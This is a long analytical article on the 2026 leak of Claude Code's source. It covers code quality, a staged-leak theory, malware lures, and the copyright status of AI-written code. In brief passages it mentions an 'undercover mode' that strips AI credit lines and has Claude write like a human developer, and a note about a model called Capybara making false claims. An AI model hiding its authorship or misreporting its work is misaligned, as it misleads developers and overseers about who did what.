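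The numbers differ partly because they were rising by the hour and partly because the reports describe different repositories, often without naming them. The network that GitHub disabled over `nirholas/claude-code` had about 8,100 repositories, so it can't be the one with 40,000 or 82,000 forks. A better candidate is `instructkr/claude-code`, which later became claw-code. In *The plumbing behind Claude Code*, Khare describes spending a day reading the leaked source there.

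Claw-code's well-known star count probably includes some people who starred the leaked code rather than the rewrite, because a repository keeps its stars when the owner replaces the files.

Reports differ on the size of the leak. Aras gives the source map as 57 megabytes and most others as 59.8, which is the same size if Aras counts a megabyte as 1,048,576 bytes and the others count it as a million. bits-bytes-nn's *Claude Code Exposed* (2026) counts over 4,600 source files, while others count about 1,900. The larger number may include outside libraries, because a source map can cover every file that went into the bundle.

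### Arguments over the quality of the code

Pandey, in *I Read All 520K Lines of Claude Code's Source*, called the code one of the most impressive pieces of software engineering Pandey had ever seen, and thought every line came from "someone who's been burned by production at 3 AM". But Boris Cherny had said in December that Claude wrote all of Cherny's own contributions. Khare was more restrained, calling the code "not magic, just good engineering".

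In *Inside Claude Code's Source Code*, 0xlumos admired the main loop, the way the harness runs tools together and the permission classifier, but questioned other choices. 0xlumos wrote that all large programs have weak spots, but that this one runs commands on its users' machines and comes from a company with more than $10 billion in funding.

The harshest review was Tech Trenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself*. Its main exhibit is a function in the file `print.ts` that is 3,167 lines long, with 486 points where the program can take different paths and 12 levels of nesting. Nesting means putting one condition inside another:

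```
if (loggedIn) {
  if (pluginLoaded) {
    if (!rateLimited) {
      runTool();
    }
  }
}
```

A programmer has to keep three conditions in mind to understand `runTool()` here, and would have to keep about twelve in mind at the deepest point in `print.ts`. The function in `print.ts` also handled many unrelated jobs, including rate limits, logins to Amazon's cloud and loading plugins. A commenter on Hacker News thought it should have been eight to ten separate modules. That seems right, because when so much code shares one function, a change to the login code can break the plugins, and it is hard to test either alone.

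Other readers complained of repeated code. One reviewed a list of twelve criticisms circulating online and thought five pointed to real problems, including several pieces of code duplicated in slightly different styles.

Some of the criticism was wrong. Tech Trenches gives `QueryEngine.ts` 46,000 lines, and InfoQ gives almost the same figure. The file is only about 47 kilobytes, so each line would have to be about one character long. Somebody evidently mistook the file size for a line count. Tech Trenches also lists two other files at 29,000 and 25,000 lines. The three files would total 100,000 lines, but the same article says the whole core has 64,464.

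Tech Trenches also quotes a developer's comment about auto-compact, the feature that summarises long conversations. The feature had failed at least 50 times in a row in 1,279 sessions, "wasting ~250K API calls/day globally". The article accuses Anthropic of documenting the bug and shipping it anyway, but it also describes the fix, three lines that switch auto-compact off for the session after repeated failures. The comment seems to explain why those lines were added. If so, Anthropic deserves criticism for letting the waste get that large, but it had found, measured and fixed the bug.

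Bram Cohen, the creator of the file-sharing system BitTorrent, described the leaked code in *The Cult Of Vibe Coding Is Insane* as the result of "dogfooding" (using your own product) "run amok". He thought it sensible for Anthropic to build Claude Code with Claude Code, but ridiculous to make a point of never looking at the result. In May, Mario Zechner made a similar complaint in The Wall Street Journal's *Vibe-Coded AI ‘Slop’ Is Flooding the World With Potentially Dangerous Code* (2026), blaming Claude Code's high memory use on its developers' use of AI. Zechner wrote Pi, a rival harness with a deliberately small core.

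Fabisevich (2026), in *The Claude Code Leak*, agreed that the code was "garbage" but pointed out that Claude Code sold extremely well anyway, so customers evidently cared more about what it did for them than about the quality of its code. This is a good answer to the claim that messy code dooms a product, but it doesn't show that the mess was harmless, because Anthropic's programmers, or Claude, will have to work around it for years.

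huizhou92 reports that users had complained for months about long sessions consuming too many tokens. A developer on Reddit used Codex to search the leaked code for the cause and found that Claude Code dropped its record of which extra tools it had already listed for the model when a user resumed a session.

### Whether the harness, the roadmap or the model mattered most

TechTalks' *Why harness engineering is becoming the new AI moat* (2026) took the leak as evidence that the harness had become a company's "moat", an advantage that rivals can't easily copy. eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* argued that the competition was now over who had the best harness. Raschka pointed out that the same models seem much more capable in Claude Code or Codex than in a plain chat window.

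Raschka's comparison shows that a model benefits from a harness, but not that Anthropic's harness is better than others. A better test keeps the model and changes the harness. Barbaste and colleagues describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which a program repeatedly revised a very simple agent. The final version solved 71.9 percent of SWE-bench Verified problems, and the improved harness also worked with models from other families. The gains came from the tools, the long-term memory and the code between the model and its tools, while changing the system prompt alone did not help.

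If Claude Code works the same way, its prompts, which excited many readers, were among the less valuable parts of the leak, and the readable code for tools and memory would have been more useful to other developers. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ called the source "basically a reference manual for how to design an LLM-based agent".

Small teams with no experience building harnesses probably learned the most from the leak. OpenAI and Google already had working harnesses, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic Can’t Cover Up Its Claude Code Leak Fast Enough* noted that Anthropic's model weights were still secret.

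Others thought the code mattered less than the plans in it. Axios stressed that competitors now had a detailed list of unreleased features, and a commenter on Hacker News argued that a company can rewrite code in a week but can't take back a roadmap. That is true, but a roadmap also goes out of date. Anthropic released Buddy and Ultraplan within two weeks, which gave rivals very little warning. Rivals had months to prepare for a background assistant like KAIROS, but the idea wasn't much of a secret. Gizmodo compared KAIROS to OpenClaw, which was already popular.

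Nobody has shown that OpenAI, Google or another large competitor worked from the leaked files. They could have borrowed an idea without leaving any trace, though their lawyers had good reason to keep engineers away from the code. The clearest copies came from small projects, such as claw-code and Cathedral AI's version of autoDream. Barbaste and colleagues call Claude Code "the reference others copy", and by July OpenHands, an open-source agent, could read plugins made for it. That did not require the leak, because the plugin format had to be public for outside programmers to write plugins. The hook names that Codex copied were also public.

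### The theory that Anthropic leaked it on purpose

Anthropic had exposed details of future products twice in one week, which made some people suspicious. *The Great Claude Code Leak of 2026*, a widely shared article, asked in its title whether the leak was an accident, incompetence or "the Best PR Stunt in AI History". Vucense, a technology site, set out the case for a stunt: the code was tidy and well documented, and the features it revealed were so appealing that the leak resembled a product launch. Gizmodo added that Anthropic might have wanted to interest investors, since it was reportedly planning to sell shares to the public later in the year.

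The timing of Buddy fits the theory rather well, since its planned publicity was to start the day after the leak.

Vucense concluded that the technical case for an accident was strong, but two of its arguments are weak. It cites the bug in Bun, which didn't affect Claude Code. It also says that nobody would have arranged the attack on axios for the same time, but an unrelated attack is not evidence of Anthropic's intentions.

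Anthropic's actions before and after the leak suggest that it was not a publicity stunt. The company had made the same mistake in February 2025, when it had much less to gain from publicity. After the second leak it sent a takedown notice, which a company seeking publicity would be unlikely to do, and the botched result made it look worse. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Gizmodo, reported an uproar inside the company.

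The contents don't look like what a marketing department would choose either. A staged leak could have included KAIROS and the pet but left out undercover mode, the search for swearing, and the note about Capybara's false claims. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic was struggling to serve its existing customers, so more attention was not what it needed most. Nobody has produced a document or a witness to support the theory, and an accident explains everything that happened.

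### Why the source was closed at all

OpenAI, Google and Mistral all developed their coding agents in public at the time, so the leak prompted the question of why Anthropic didn't do the same.

Some people assumed that Anthropic had already published Claude Code's source, because it had a public repository called `claude-code`. According to bits-bytes-nn, the repository held example hooks, configuration templates and eleven sample plugins, all under Anthropic's commercial terms, but not the source of the program itself. Engineer's Codex called Claude Code "notoriously closed down" and complained that even Anthropic's toolkit for building agents revealed almost nothing about how the program worked.

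The best argument for opening the code is that users could check what it does on their computers. They would not have needed a leak to learn about the frustration check, for example. Anthropic could still have kept unreleased features and codenames in a private copy. But opening the code would have made it easier to adapt for unauthorised use of Claude subscriptions, which Anthropic was trying to stop. Competitors would also have got every improvement as soon as it came out, whereas the leak gave them one version that soon became outdated.

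Not all companies became more open after the leak. Barbaste and colleagues report that in May Google announced a closed-source successor to its open-source coding agent, Gemini CLI. Google ended Gemini CLI's service for consumers on 18 June. As of July, Anthropic had still not published Claude Code's source.

### Research based on the leaked files

Closed source had been an obstacle for researchers. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Rombaut's study of thirteen coding agents left out Claude Code because Anthropic had not published its source. They included it in their own work, using what they call a "circulated source snapshot".

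Liu and colleagues justified their use of the code in a footnote. They wrote that all their materials were publicly available, that they had used nothing "private, confidential, or unauthorized", and that the rights to the code belonged to Anthropic. They were correct about the rights, and it was fair to call the materials publicly available. The claim that nothing was unauthorized is harder to defend, because Anthropic had published the file only by accident and had been trying to get copies removed since the day of the leak.

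Aras also relied on the accident, saying that the analysis used the package Anthropic had shipped and did not redistribute any proprietary code. Khare quoted pieces of the source "for commentary and educational purposes", which echoes the language of fair use. These disclaimers don't settle the legal questions, but describing how a program works is much safer legally than posting a copy, and most of the studies only described the code.

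Ong and Vikati, in *Claude Code's Leak*, used the source for market research. They searched it for other companies' products and found more than 120 companies. GitHub had the largest entry in a list naming 489 tools whose results Claude Code shortened to a summary. The program showed other tools' results in full, which could fill the screen with raw data. Another list had 89 entries for websites, mostly documentation, that Claude could read without the user supplying an address.

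Ong and Vikati said the lists did not affect which products Claude recommended, but argued that the listed companies still had an advantage because developers prefer tools that keep the screen readable. Their argument is plausible, but the source code contains no evidence of what developers did. Ong and Vikati also said that they neither hosted nor distributed the code and wanted only to help companies make informed decisions.

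Other papers used the leak as an example without studying the code closely. *VibeGuard* (2026), an April paper on security checks for AI-generated code, cites news reports of the leak along with the Bun bug. *SDAD* (2026), an August paper on software development with agents, uses the leak to show that a commercial coding agent can reach hundreds of thousands of lines. It declines to estimate from press coverage how much of that code an AI wrote.

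### Malware disguised as the leaked code

The leak probably did the most direct harm to people who looked for a copy of the code and found a fake one. Trend Micro's *Claude Code Packaging Error Remains a Lure in an Active Campaign* (2026) dates the first malicious download to 2:05 pm Pacific time on 31 March. Zscaler found the fake repository near the top of Google's results for searches such as "leaked Claude Code".

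A GitHub page advertised a working version of Claude Code rebuilt from the source map, with "unlocked" business features and no message limits. The page could not have delivered unlimited messages, because Anthropic's servers enforce the limits. But someone who had just heard that all of Claude Code was public might easily have believed the claim.

The download was a large compressed archive containing a Windows program, `ClaudeCode_x64.exe`. It could pose as an updater for the computer's graphics driver while it installed two other programs:

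- **Vidar** steals passwords saved in the browser, cryptocurrency wallets and session tokens. A session token is what keeps a user logged in to a website, so a thief who copies one may be able to enter an account without the password.
- **GhostSocks** sends other people's internet traffic through the victim's computer. If criminals use the connection for an attack, it appears to come from the victim's home or office.

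The malware also switched off several protections in Windows Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, so victims were less likely to get a warning. The attackers later added PureLog Stealer, which steals much the same kinds of data as Vidar and runs entirely in the computer's memory to avoid detection.

Trend Micro traced the campaign back to February and found the same malware disguised as more than 25 products, including GitHub Copilot, a video generator and a YouTube downloader. When the leak became news, the attackers added Claude Code to the list, which didn't require any of Anthropic's code. GitHub blocked one of their accounts, `idbzoomh`, and they continued as `idbzoomh1`.

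By 7 April the fake repository had 838 stars and 1,060 forks, which would have made it look trustworthy. Victims had no easy way to tell whether those came from real users. People had downloaded the newest version of the archive 533 times, but Trend Micro could no longer retrieve the counts for earlier versions. The number of victims is therefore unknown and could be well above 533, although some downloads must have come from security researchers and others from people who never opened the file.

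Most repositories that mentioned the leak were not traps of this kind. Trend Micro checked 104 that appeared within a week of the leak and confirmed malware in two. However, Google was showing one of those two to people who searched for the code.

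## Whether code written mostly by AI can be copyrighted

Anthropic's takedown notice relied on the company owning a copyright in the leaked code, as would any lawsuit over a rewrite such as claw-code. Critics soon questioned whether Anthropic owned one, because US copyright law protects only what humans create and the company's staff had boasted that Claude wrote nearly all of Claude Code. Anthropic probably owns the copyright in part of the code, which would be enough to act against a complete copy, but nobody outside the company can say how large that part is.

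ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Will Anthropic stop boasting its “100% vibe coded” computer programs*, a blog post from early April, made the case against Anthropic. ("Vibe coding" means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI write it.) The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Copyright protects only human authorship, and writing prompts does not make someone an author.
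2. Claude wrote the code, and Anthropic's staff only prompted it.
3. So Anthropic may have no copyright in the code.

The blogger disputed part of the first premise and was cautious about the second, noting that no public statement showed whether Claude had written all 512,000 lines.

### The human authorship requirement

The leading case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. In 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright in a picture and named a program, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The U.S. Copyright Office refused, and a federal judge upheld the refusal. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* quotes the judge's description of human authorship as "a bedrock requirement of copyright". The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed in March 2025. According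 to Reed Smith's *Supreme Court denies certiorari in Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, four weeks before the leak.

The Copyright Act never defines "author", so the appeals court looked at how the rest of the Act uses the word. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a widow, widower or children, but a program has no lifespan or heirs. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief for a later case, repeats this reasoning and notes that other appeals courts had rejected claims involving a wildflower garden and a monkey.

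*Thaler* gives the argument against Anthropic only limited support. Thaler said that no human had created the picture, so the judges did not have to decide what happens when a person and an AI both contribute. Sena Evren, who writes a legal newsletter for developers, points out that the case concerned a picture and that no court had yet applied the rule to code from an AI coding tool. The Supreme Court's refusal to review the ruling was not an endorsement of it.

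The Copyright Office provides the main guidance on mixed works. In a January 2025 report quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, it concluded that with the technology then available, "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" to make the user an author. Someone who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare supplies only an idea, while the program determines the words, rhymes and structure. The Office compared repeatedly revising a prompt to "re-rolling" dice.

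Courts don't have to follow that report, and the Office has never said what share of a work a person must create. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) wrote in March that neither the Office nor the courts had drawn a clear line. Patents raise the same problem. In another of Thaler's cases, an appeals court held in 2022 that an AI can't be an inventor, although people may use AI to invent things.

### What Anthropic's staff said about Claude's share

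Several people at Anthropic said publicly that Claude wrote most or all of the company's code, but they were talking about different things:

| Source and date | Statement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Boris Cherny, December 2025 | Claude wrote all of Cherny's contributions | One person's recent work |
| Cherny on X, probably early 2026 | Claude writes "pretty much 100% of our code" | Apparently the Claude Code team's current work |
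| Mike Krieger, by early April 2026 | "Claude products and Claude code are being entirely written by Claude" | Anthropic's products |
| The Anthropic Institute, June 2026 | Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code merged as of May | New code across the company |

The two middle quotations come from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, which identifies Krieger as Anthropic's chief product officer and doesn't date either remark. Cherny's post probably dates from early 2026, because it says Claude had written all of Cherny's code for more than two months, and the blog says this began in November. Rentier Digital traces the last figure to *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Whalesbook's *Anthropic Flags Recursive AI Risks Amid IPO Filing* adds that Claude's share had been in the low single digits in early 2025. Neither website is a strong source, but the rise they describe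 fits the other statements.

These statements describe what Claude was writing at the time, but the leaked program had been growing for over a year. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, when people apparently still wrote almost all of the company's code, and some of their work may have survived into version 2.1.88. But a team building a coding agent had good reason to use it early, and Claude could have rewritten the older files since. Staff also had a commercial reason to round up Claude's share of the code, because they were advertising Claude Code.

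"Written by Claude" also leaves open how closely people directed the work or revised it afterwards. Cherny's post is the most awkward for Anthropic on this point, because he wrote "I don't even make small edits by hand", and editing is one of the surest ways for a person to gain some copyright in AI-written code. He also said he shipped 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before. In a ten-hour day, 22 would leave about 27 minutes for each. Some may have been tiny, so the numbers don't prove that Cherny was careless, but they make it hard to argue that he shaped every line.

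### How much direction makes someone an author

Long before language models existed, courts had to decide whether a person who gives instructions for a work is its author. The Copyright Office cites two useful cases on this question in its brief.

In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman told programmers what tasks a program should perform and how it should sort data. She wrote none of the code, and an appeals court held that she was not an author. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man collected maps and gave a printing firm detailed directions for combining them. Another appeals court held that he could be the author, because the printers only carried out what he had already decided.

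Most work with Claude Code falls somewhere between these cases. Evren describes a programmer who types "build a rate limiting module for the API" (code that restricts how often a user can send requests), gets five files back, runs the tests and accepts them. That programmer has done little more than the woman in *S.O.S.* A programmer who dictated every line would be more like Andrien, but typing the code would be faster. Evren thinks copyright probably covers modules that a person substantially redirected and probably doesn't cover code that a person accepted word for word. Evren considers the cases in between uncertain.

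Anthropic could argue that the Office's view of prompts fits image generators better than coding agents. The Office relied heavily on the text-to-image program Midjourney. One prompt, "celadon owl pitcher", produced twelve quite different pitchers. The user could accept a picture or try again, and earlier attempts apparently had no effect on later ones. In a footnote to its brief, the Office set aside newer models that let people edit an image in stages by describing the changes.

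Claude Code is more like those newer models than like Midjourney. It remembers the conversation and edits existing files, so a programmer can tell it to move one check into a separate function and leave everything else alone. This gives the programmer far more control than "re-rolling" suggests. But *S.O.S.* also involved software, and the programmers there could presumably follow detailed requests too. The comparison helps Anthropic most with code that its staff directed almost line by line, and Cherny's 22 pull requests in a day don't suggest that they usually worked this way.

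### An example with three files

An invented program with three files shows how the rules would apply:

| File | How it came about | What copyright probably protects |
|---|---|---|
| `pets.ts`, 300 lines | Maya wrote it by hand | Maya's original expression |
| `login.ts`, 400 lines | Claude wrote it, then Tom rewrote 150 lines and reorganised the file | Tom's 150 lines and perhaps the new organisation |
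| `export.ts`, 1,000 lines | Lena typed "add PDF export" and accepted the result unread | Nothing |

In `login.ts`, Tom's changes have to be creative. Correcting 150 spelling mistakes would not be enough.

People wrote 450 of the 1,700 lines in the finished program, or about 26 percent. Yet the company could truthfully say that Claude wrote 82 percent, because Claude produced the first draft of 1,400 lines. Readers can infer little about copyright from such a percentage unless the speaker explains how they counted.

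The company might also have a copyright in the collection as a whole. Michael Justus, a lawyer, explains in *AI Makes Securing Copyright Protection for Software Code Tricky* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that a person can gain one by creatively choosing and arranging AI-written pieces, without writing any code. But two or three pieces may be too few, and an obvious arrangement doesn't count, so the three files above would probably not qualify. Claude Code's roughly 1,900 files are a better candidate, but only if people, rather than Claude, decided how to divide up the program.

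Lawyers call the copyright in a collection "thin" because it protects the arrangement and not the pieces. Someone could still copy one AI-written file out of the collection.

Text that people wrote for the program may have firmer protection than the code around it. The Copyright Office made a similar distinction with the graphic novel *Zarya of the Dawn*, protecting the human author's words but not the Midjourney pictures. If Anthropic's staff wrote Claude Code's system prompt, tool descriptions and comments, the company could own them even where it doesn't own the surrounding code, but Claude may have drafted those too.

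The three files also show why how much of the code Anthropic owns matters less for exact copies than for rewrites. Someone who posts only `export.ts` copies nothing that belongs to the company, but posting all three files also copies Maya's and Tom's work, and it is no defence that 74 percent of the code was free to copy. In March 2026 people posted the complete source, so Anthropic needed only some human-written expression in it to have a valid complaint.

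A translation into Python is different because a court would exclude the lines Claude wrote, along with ideas and standard techniques, before comparing the two programs. If people wrote only a small part of Claude Code, claw-code's developers might have copied very little that Anthropic owns, even if they followed the original closely.

### Employment contracts

Companies normally own the code their employees write at work. Under the doctrine of work made for hire, US law treats the employer as the author, so a corporation can be an author without being human. This does not necessarily mean that Anthropic owns whatever its staff produce with Claude.

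Thaler tried a version of this argument, claiming that the Creativity Machine had worked for him much as an employee would. Yuan explains in *AI, Copyright Law, and Work-Made-For-Hire* that the argument failed because the doctrine determines who owns a copyright once a human has created something, and in Thaler's case no human had.

In the three-file example, the company owns what Maya and Tom wrote. Lena's contract gives it any rights she has in `export.ts`, but she has none. Evren writes that an employer owns code whether an employee typed it or Claude generated it. That is true between the company and Lena, who can't sell the file to a competitor if her contract forbids it. But the contract doesn't stop a stranger who never signed it from copying the file.

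The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's customers. Anthropic's terms assign them any rights in what Claude writes for them, but the company can't transfer a copyright that doesn't exist.

### Registration and the record of who wrote what

Anthropic could send takedown notices without registering its copyright, but it would need to register before suing. The Innovation Attorney found no public confirmation that it had registered.

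An applicant must tell the U.S. Copyright Office if a work contains more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material, and must exclude that material from the claim. According to Bloomberg Government, an applicant can exclude "source code generated by artificial intelligence" without identifying the specific lines. In January 2026 the office said it had registered thousands of works that people created using AI.

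If a work has a registration certificate, courts presume that the copyright is valid and that the stated facts are correct, though the other side can try to prove otherwise. An applicant who hides the AI's part risks losing this advantage. In 2023 a federal court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the applicant had knowingly failed to exclude someone else's work. Anthropic could avoid that risk with a short statement excluding the AI-written code, but in a lawsuit it would still have to show which parts people had written and that the defendant had copied them. Justus thinks it is unclear how a company can best do that when people and AI agents work on the same code.

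The usual evidence of who wrote the code is the project's history. Evren advises programmers to write commit messages that record their own decisions, such as "rewrote error handling from scratch". A message like "Add rate limiting module" doesn't show who did the work. Claude Code's normal credit line, "Co-Authored-By: Claude", is only slightly better. It shows that Claude took part, but it could appear on a commit that a programmer had half rewritten or on one that the programmer had never read.

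Undercover mode makes this evidence harder to trust, because it removes the credit line and instructs Claude to write like a human developer. Someone reading the history of a public project could mistake Claude's work for an employee's. The mode probably had little effect on the leaked code, though, because it stays off in the private repositories that Anthropic has listed, and Claude Code's own repository was probably among them.

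Anthropic may have unusually good records. If employees kept Claude Code's session files, a court could see what each person asked for and whether anyone changed the result. The files could hurt Anthropic as easily as help it, since they would also show how often people accepted code after a one-line request.

### Whether the takedown notices were false

The Innovation Attorney warned that Anthropic could face legal trouble over its takedown notices if a court later ruled that copyright did not protect the AI-written parts. Section 512(f) applies only to knowing misrepresentation, so Anthropic's opponents would quote Krieger's "entirely written by Claude" to argue that the company knew it had no copyright.

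The claim would still be weak. The copies that Anthropic complained about contained the whole program, so its statement that they infringed was true if employees had written even a modest part of it. If they had written none of it, Anthropic could reply that it sincerely believed otherwise. Krieger described how the company makes software, but he did not admit that nobody owns the result. With no ruling on AI-written code, it would be very hard to prove that Anthropic knew how a court would decide. A claim over the company's March 2025 notices would be even weaker, because they concerned code written when Claude reportedly produced very little of the company's software.

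The case against the company would be stronger if a court had already ruled that code like `export.ts` has no copyright, and the company then demanded the removal of that one file even though its own records showed that Lena had accepted it without reading it. The company would then have much more trouble claiming an honest mistake.

A user whose copy GitHub had removed could also have raised the question by filing a counter-notice arguing that the code was not copyrightable. To keep the copy offline, Anthropic would then have had to register its copyright claim and sue. But the user would have risked a federal lawsuit over a program that was easy to find elsewhere, and could have lost even if humans had written only a few hundred lines of it.

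### Allen v. Perlmutter and the 2026 share prospectus

The next important ruling will probably come from *Allen v. Perlmutter*. Jason Allen won an art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with a picture he made in Midjourney using at least 624 prompts. He then touched it up in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. The Copyright Office was willing to register his own changes if he gave up any claim to the original Midjourney image. He refused and sued.

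According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*, Allen accuses the Office of a double standard, because photographers get a copyright even when chance plays a part in their pictures. The Office replies that the photographer in the Supreme Court's classic 1884 case had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and arranged the light, whereas Allen supplied ideas and Midjourney determined how they were expressed. Allen's comparison has some force, since even a photograph taken with very little planning can be protected. But a photographer at least chooses what is in front of the camera, and Allen could not choose what Midjourney would produce.

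The case was still undecided on 7 July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), and no ruling is known as of December. Frankfurt Kurnit expects it to be the first case to directly address how much creative direction is enough for copyright.

Allen's lawsuit may not settle whether code written mostly by AI can be copyrighted. The Copyright Office argues that the judge should ask only whether its refusal to register his work was reasonable, and the judge could uphold that refusal because Allen would not exclude the Midjourney image from his claim. A Colorado trial court's ruling also wouldn't bind courts elsewhere, and its reasoning might not apply to coding agents, which differ from the version of Midjourney that Allen used.

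Ownership of the code also became a question for investors when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. On 26 October, the company filed its share prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026), published the next day, examined the prospectus's statements on copyright. The passage it quotes covers the legal risk of training models on other people's works, but not who owns the code that Claude writes.

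Anthropic might have a stronger claim in Britain. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a computer-generated work with no human author can still have copyright. The law treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for creating the work as its author, and the protection lasts 50 years. Under that rule, Lena's employer could claim `export.ts`. But British law also requires a work to be original. Courts usually judge this by looking for the author's own creative choices, and it is unclear how they would apply that test to a work in which nobody made such choices. In December 2024 the British government asked for views on abolishing the rule for computer-generated works.

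## The charge that Anthropic applied a double standard on copyright

Critics accused Anthropic of a double standard over its takedown notice to GitHub. When it sent the notice, music publishers were suing it over song lyrics, and it had already agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate sites. In both cases it argued that US copyright law allowed it to train Claude on other people's work without permission. The charge is mostly wrong as a legal argument, because posting a copy of a program is different from training a model on it, but it is fairer as a criticism of how Anthropic behaved.

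### Ball's argument

Two weeks after the leak, the journalist James Ball made the charge more carefully than most in *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction* (2026), an article for the website Tech Policy Press. Ball saw nothing hypocritical in claiming that one use of a work infringes copyright and another doesn't. Music companies often defend one copyright lawsuit while bringing another.

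Ball's objection concerned the pirated books. Anthropic's lawyers had argued that it shouldn't matter whether a book came from a pirate site if the company's use of it was "transformative", meaning that it made something new instead of replacing the original. When its own code circulated without permission, Anthropic wanted the copies removed, which Ball called "close to the opposite position". Ball thought the contradiction would be worst if Anthropic took action against a company that used the leaked code to improve its own models.

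Ball disclosed a financial interest in the settlement, which covers two of Ball's books. They would bring in roughly $6,000, and a publisher may be entitled to half. But the parties had agreed on the amount months earlier, so the article couldn't increase the payment. Readers can also check Ball's account of the lawyers' arguments against the judge's.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. Judge William Alsup ruled on fair use on 23 June 2025, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). According to the ruling, Anthropic had downloaded three collections that it knew to be pirated:

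- Books3, with 196,640 books, in early 2021
- at least five million copies from Library Genesis, in June 2021
- at least two million copies from the Pirate Library Mirror, in July 2022

Anthropic could have bought the books but wanted to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog". From 2024 it bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them, while keeping the pirated copies.

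In March 2025 Anthropic asked Alsup to rule that its copying was fair use. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says ‘Fair Use’ Dooms Authors’ AI Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) quotes the company's description of the training as "transformative in the extreme". Its lawyers argued that Anthropic had copied the books only for training and that the pirated copies were reasonably necessary for it. They said that any bad faith in downloading the books should not decide the question. They relied on the *Sega* case about compatible games, arguing that the court had looked only at the ultimate use of a game company's copies. They added that the authors would also have earned nothing if Anthropic had borrowed the books or bought them second-hand.

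Anthropic's lawyers accepted that a good purpose doesn't excuse all piracy, though Ball's summary could suggest otherwise. At the hearing, they told Alsup that "you can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose" and then take any textbook you want. They also accepted that fair use would not excuse someone who kept pirated copies for other purposes.

Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use and "exceedingly transformative", and that Anthropic could scan books it had bought. But he found that it had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. The lawyers' concession hurt Anthropic on this point, because the company had kept books even after deciding not to train on them. Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated copies.

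The trial never took place. Anthropic signed the outline of a settlement in August 2025, without admitting wrongdoing, and the court approved it in July 2026. The court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) gives these figures:

| | |
|---|---|
| Total | $1.5 billion |
| Works covered | 482,460 |
| Works claimed by April 2026 | 440,490 (91.3 percent) |
| Estimated payment per work | About $3,000 |

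The list of works is much shorter than seven million, partly because Anthropic had several copies of some books. To qualify, a book also needed a standard identification number and a timely US copyright registration, which excluded many authors. Authors whose books are on the list gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying and training, but kept any claims over what Claude writes and over anything the company did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

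Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), a blog post for authors, reports that the judge awarded the lawyers $101.5 million of the $187.5 million they had requested in fees, which left $3,127 per claimed work. Publishers normally get half of that if their contracts are still in force. By early September, two groups of lawyers and one author had filed appeals.

### Posting code and training on books

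Dykema argues that Anthropic's two positions are "not formally inconsistent", because training a model is a different act from copying leaked code to recreate a competing product. The difference is even clearer for the exact copies on GitHub. If somebody posted the full text of Bartz's novel *The Lost Night* there, Bartz could send a takedown notice much like Anthropic's, and none of the company's arguments about training would defend the post.

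Anthropic's own defence depends on the distinction between training on a work and distributing copies of it. Alsup ruled in its favour on training partly because the authors who sued didn't allege that Claude had given users copies of their books. If it had, Alsup wrote, they would have "a different case". The people who posted Claude Code's source gave complete copies to anyone who wanted one. GitHub's removal of thousands of unrelated repositories was a serious mistake, but it doesn't affect whether Anthropic could object to those copies.

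The reply works less well for the pirated books. Library Genesis distributes complete copies without permission, as the GitHub users did. Anthropic can argue without contradiction that uploading a book infringes copyright but downloading it for training does not. It then has to admit, though, that it relied on the kind of copying it later asked GitHub to stop to build its early library.

### A rival that trains on the leaked code

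There is no sign that Anthropic has taken action against anyone for training a model on the leaked code. If a rival did so, Anthropic would find it hard to object to the training itself, since it had persuaded Alsup that training is fair use. The rule of judicial estoppel also allows US judges to stop a party from contradicting an argument that won it an earlier case.

Anthropic would also struggle to demand a licence fee. On 20 April 2026, three weeks after the leak, it argued in the song-lyrics case that the music publishers had no right to a market in training licences, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). It is not yet clear whether that argument will succeed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reports that Judge Eumi Lee heard the case on 21 October without ruling. Law360's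 *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that the judge called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" at a hearing.

Anthropic could object without contradicting itself if the rival's model reproduced the code for its users, because Alsup did not rule out such claims. But in the lyrics case, Anthropic argues that the direct infringer is the person who types the prompt, not the company that runs the model. By that reasoning, the direct infringers would be the rival's customers.

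Anthropic could also complain that the rival had kept the leaked files in a permanent library, which Alsup had held against Anthropic. A company may rely on a rule it once opposed, so Anthropic could make this argument, though doing so would be embarrassing. Alsup's reasoning would also fit the leak poorly, because he stressed that Anthropic could have bought the books. Nobody could buy Claude Code's source, and a rival that took the file from npm got it from Anthropic.

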